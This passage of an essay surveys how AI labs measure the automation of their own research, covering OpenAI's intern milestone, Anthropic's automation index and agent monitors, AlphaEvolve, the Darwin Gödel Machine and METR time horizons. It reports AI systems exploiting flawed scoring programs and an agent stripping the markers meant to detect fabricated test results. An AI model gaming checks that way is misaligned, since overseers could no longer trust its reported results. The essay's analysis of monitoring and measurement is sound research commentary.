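The people inside these companies do not all want the same thing either. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay on the growing dangers the same weekend that the company published its progress. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Anthropic's Clark writes in his newsletter that about 1,337 employees, including senior people at all the major Western laboratories, have asked the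 American government to help them pace AI progress.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI has named intermediate results and set dates for them, which few people in the history of this goal have done. In October 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, Altman set deadlines of September 2026 for an intern-level AI research assistant and March 2028 for a more capable AI researcher. He conceded at the time that OpenAI might totally fail. Pachocki described the later system as able to deliver larger research projects autonomously.

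On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the first target, "according to our measurements". It defines a research intern as a system that "can carry out well-defined research tasks" under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher days. The definition includes no success rate, so a system that completed only one such task in twenty would meet it.

OpenAI did publish figures on how its agents perform. (An agent is an AI system that takes actions on its own, such as editing files and running programs.) Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Suppose, for illustration, that agents succeed at 60% of tasks of that length and that 55% of those successes needed help. Then they complete only

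$$0.60 \times (1 - 0.55) = 0.27$$

or 27% of the tasks unaided. A task of a few days is several times longer, and OpenAI reports that agents need more steering as tasks get more complex. None of this disqualifies the system as an intern, since human interns need help too. It does mean that the milestone is compatible with a person rescuing most of the harder jobs.

The classifier that judged success was itself an AI agent, and OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. If agents fail more often in those sessions, the published success rates are too high.

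Other figures show how much work OpenAI delegates to AI. By mid-August the median member of its research organisation was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. The organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. eWeek notes that this ratio measures delegation and doesn't mean the agents could replace three researchers for every one employed. An eight-hour agent run counts as a full day even if a person could finish the same job in an hour.

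The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August, though OpenAI notes that its computing power had grown greatly too. High-level planning was still a minimal part of the agents' output, and people still chose the priorities, judged the results and decided what to scale up. Researchers now ask each other for help less often, a small sign of change that is harder to explain away. Attendance fell at the regular sessions some teams held to help colleagues with their experiments, and one team has stopped holding them.

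An outsider can't check the claim that OpenAI has its intern, because the company chose the tasks, the definition and the judge. The 2028 target has the same problem, because "larger research projects" could mean a month's work or five years'. If OpenAI announces an automated researcher in March 2028, people may disagree about whether it has one. A simple remedy would be to choose the projects beforehand, deposit them with an outside body, and let that body judge how many the system had completed.

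### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic has started to measure how far AI research has been automated, but it has set no date for an automated researcher. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) introduces three sets of figures: how much AI research and development is done by AI, how well people and software oversee the agents, and how computing power is allocated.

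The first set includes Anthropic's R&D Automation Index. As Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains, the index uses a scale that Epoch AI devised, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. It collaborated on or led more than 90%. Anthropic found no part of the work at AL5, where a system would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy the solution.

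Anthropic used its own models to rate the work from internal records, including Slack messages. The models may overrate the contribution of models like themselves, and people may write more about Claude when it is new and interesting. Anthropic could measure the models' bias by asking people to rate a sample of the same tasks without seeing the models' ratings. The outside evaluators it has promised to admit will also monitor such figures.

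A scale with only a few steps can also make steady progress look sudden. If a quarter of the company's tasks were just short of AL4 in February and just past it in August, the index would jump by 25 points, from 1% to 26%, even though Claude's part in each task had changed only slightly. Such a jump may still matter to the company, but it would not be a reason to expect 51% six months later.

The index doesn't measure speed either. If Claude did 26% of the work in no time at all and the rest took as long as before, research would go

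$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.26} \approx 1.35$$

times as fast. At 90% it would go ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. Most of the acceleration would come from automating the last few per cent, which is the part that Anthropic's staff say they still do better than Claude: seeing the bigger picture, choosing problems and recognising a dead end. This is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, and Anthropic has already run into it. Once Claude was writing most of the code, people could not review it fast enough.

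The same arithmetic helps to reconcile two of Anthropic's claims. In March 2026 the median researcher it polled reported producing four times as much with AI as without. But in its Risk Report of August 2026, the company judged that AI had made its research significantly faster, but did not yet believe it was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). If people do two thirds of the work four times as fast and the rest at the usual speed, the whole takes half as long. Both claims can therefore be true if AI speeds up less than two thirds of the work. Anthropic also thinks the fourfold figure was somewhat too high.

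In November, less than three months later, METR found that the test scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. This moves the best estimate close to the doubling that Anthropic had not yet seen. It doesn't flatly contradict the Risk Report, because Anthropic compared its research with what it would have managed without AI, whereas METR compared one period with an earlier one. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. According to Sam McCandlish's statement in ETV Bharat, METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own, though by default the pace could increase further.

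Anthropic's remaining figures concern control. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. A monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or over 21,000 of the more than a billion made in a month. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for automated review, and about 50 of these reached a person. A low rate of blocking could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses much of their misbehaviour. Planting known misbehaviour among the ordinary work and counting how much the monitor caught would help to tell which. In a sample week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development.

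### Tests with a fixed goal

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

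This is good evidence that Claude has improved, since the task and the checks stayed the same, but not that Anthropic can now train its products 52 times as fast. The company warns that the size of the gain depends on how much the starting code can be improved, and engineers have already removed most of the waste from the code that trains its large models. The human comparison is also incomplete, because it shows how long a person takes to reach a fourfold speedup but not how much speedup a person could achieve in a month.

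In a more ambitious experiment, also from April 2026, a group of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Results were measured by how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. They proposed and tested the ideas themselves, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rule. The method also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

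Anthropic has also tried to test its models' judgement. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher had made a poor choice, showed a model the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. With so few cases, chance could move either figure by about eight points. The models did much worse on 127 other moments where the researcher had chosen well, winning only about 20% of the time.

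### Two systems that improve programs

Some researchers have built the loop directly on a small scale, as in AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. A person supplies a program and a second program that scores it. AlphaEvolve prompts a language model to propose changes to the first program, runs and scores each new version, and gives the best versions back to the model as starting points for further changes. The program evolves through this selection over many rounds.

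AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969 requires. A scheduling rule it discovered for Google's data centres recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing power. AlphaEvolve also sped up one component of the software that trains Gemini, Google's main language model, by 23%, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

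AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so in that last result the AI helped to train its own successor. But this feedback is weak, because making one component 23% faster cut the total training time by only 1%. That component can't have taken much more than a twentieth of the time. Halving the training time in steps of 1% would take 69 rounds, and AlphaEvolve's developers reported that each round of improving the next version took months. AlphaEvolve doesn't change its own design or the language model inside it, except through such savings.

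Later in 2025, a group including the mathematician Terence Tao tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on most of them and improved on several. The group also found that it exploited flaws in scoring programs to earn high scores without solving the problems. Google began offering AlphaEvolve to its cloud customers in December.

The Darwin Gödel Machine goes further, because it edits itself. Researchers at the University of British Columbia and the Japanese company Sakana AI published it in the same month as AlphaEvolve. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that would rewrite any part of itself once it had proved the change beneficial. Nobody can produce such proofs for realistic programs, so the new system uses testing instead. It starts as a simple coding agent, which rewrites its own code to make a new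 agent. If the new agent still works, the system tests it on programming problems and adds it to an archive. The system can choose any agent in the archive to produce the next one, so a version with a mediocre score can still lead to successful ones.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on a set of problems from SWE-bench, a test built from real software faults, had risen from 20% to 50%. On a second test, which uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 31%. The agent had given itself better tools for editing files and learnt to write several solutions and choose among them. Progress was slower when the researchers removed either the self-editing or the archive.

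The language model inside the agent never changed, which limited what the loop could achieve. Ordinary training of new models soon achieved much more. Anthropic reports that models went from low single-digit scores on SWE-bench to nearly full marks in two years. The loop also produced agents that cheated. When the researchers tried to stop agents from making up test results, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect made-up results.

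A deeper difficulty, which Walsh had raised in general terms, is that an agent that is good at a task may not be good at improving itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine selects agents mainly by how well they solve programming problems, on the assumption that better programmers are better at improving themselves. In October 2025 a group that included Schmidhuber tested this assumption and found that an agent's own score predicted its descendants' performance poorly. A system that selected agents by their descendants' performance did better with less computing. The result is modest and comes from small systems, but it is among the few that measure recursive improvement directly. If the same is true of large models, a company can't tell from a model's test scores how much the model will help improve its successors.

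### Longer tasks and open questions

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of agents' ability to work alone. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Anthropic cites horizons of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. The horizon has recently doubled about every four months. If that rate held, a twelve-hour horizon would grow to 160 hours, a working month, in about fifteen months.

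METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview has a time horizon of "at least" sixteen hours. It considers longer estimates unreliable because too few of its present tasks are long enough. In March 2026 it also corrected an assumption in its method, which lowered its earlier estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

A horizon at 50% success is less impressive than it sounds for work that depends on every step. A project made of ten such tasks in a row would succeed about once in a thousand attempts:

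$$0.5^{10} \approx 0.001$$

An agent that can detect its failures and try again will do far better than this. Its success then depends on whether it can tell a good result from a bad one. Checking whether a program runs faster is easy, but judging whether a research finding is true and worth knowing is hard.

OpenAI and Anthropic both still rely on people to decide which research is worth doing, and Anthropic reports that Claude is well behind them at choosing goals. But Anthropic argues that AI rarely advances through flashes of insight, and that most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. If so, agents without much judgement could still greatly speed up the field while a few people directed them. Anthropic also expects that judgement may be another ability that AI lacks for a time and then acquires. The rise from 51%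 to 64% on researchers' wrong turns is slight evidence for this, though the 20% on their good decisions shows how much judgement AI still lacks.

### Faster research or an intelligence explosion?

OpenAI could meet its 2028 deadline without starting an intelligence explosion. If the returns parameter *r* is below 1, its research would speed up at first and then gradually slow.

Acceleration could also begin before anyone reaches such a milestone. In its review of Anthropic's February Risk Report, METR objected that the company had overlooked the possibility that AI research could speed up substantially before it was fully automated. Even if human researchers still chose every project, each new model might speed up their work enough for the next one to arrive sooner. Neither a high nor a low share of work done by AI is therefore a reliable sign of whether an explosion is happening.

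In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose measures that would come closer to such a programme. They doubt that scores on capability tests reflect how much research companies have automated. One alternative is capital's share of research spending. If a company spends nine dollars on chips and software for every dollar it pays its researchers, that share is 90%. A rising share may mean that machines are taking over the researchers' work, or only that chips have become more expensive. Other proposed measures would track whether automation speeds up progress in AI's abilities more than progress in its safety, and whether people can still oversee research as it moves faster. OpenAI wants self-improvement to be "aligned", but both deadlines it has set concern ability.

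Anthropic describes three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls, either for lack of electricity and chips or because making models larger can't give them good judgement. In the second, AI research speeds up, with AI doing most of the work and people setting its direction. In the third, AI systems build their own successors, and the supply of computing power determines the pace. Anthropic thinks the evidence points to the second.

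Even the last would be a singularity only in some senses. It would start Good's intelligence explosion, but Kurzweil's transformation of human life would also need a great deal of work that no AI company has planned. Anthropic points out that greater intelligence would not remove the need to wait decades to learn a drug's long-term effects, or allow an election to be held before the constitution permits it.

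The companies have a research programme, but its aim is to automate AI research. It has dated targets, sub-problems and some measurements, although the companies mostly evaluate their own results. Discovery Loop's plan to improve its own architectures first comes closest to a programme for recursive self-improvement. OpenAI and Anthropic have not set a milestone for the step on which Good's argument depends, a series of successors that each arrive sooner than the last without more chips or staff. If OpenAI misses its March 2028 deadline, it will have learnt that research is harder to automate than it hoped, but very little about whether automated research would accelerate.
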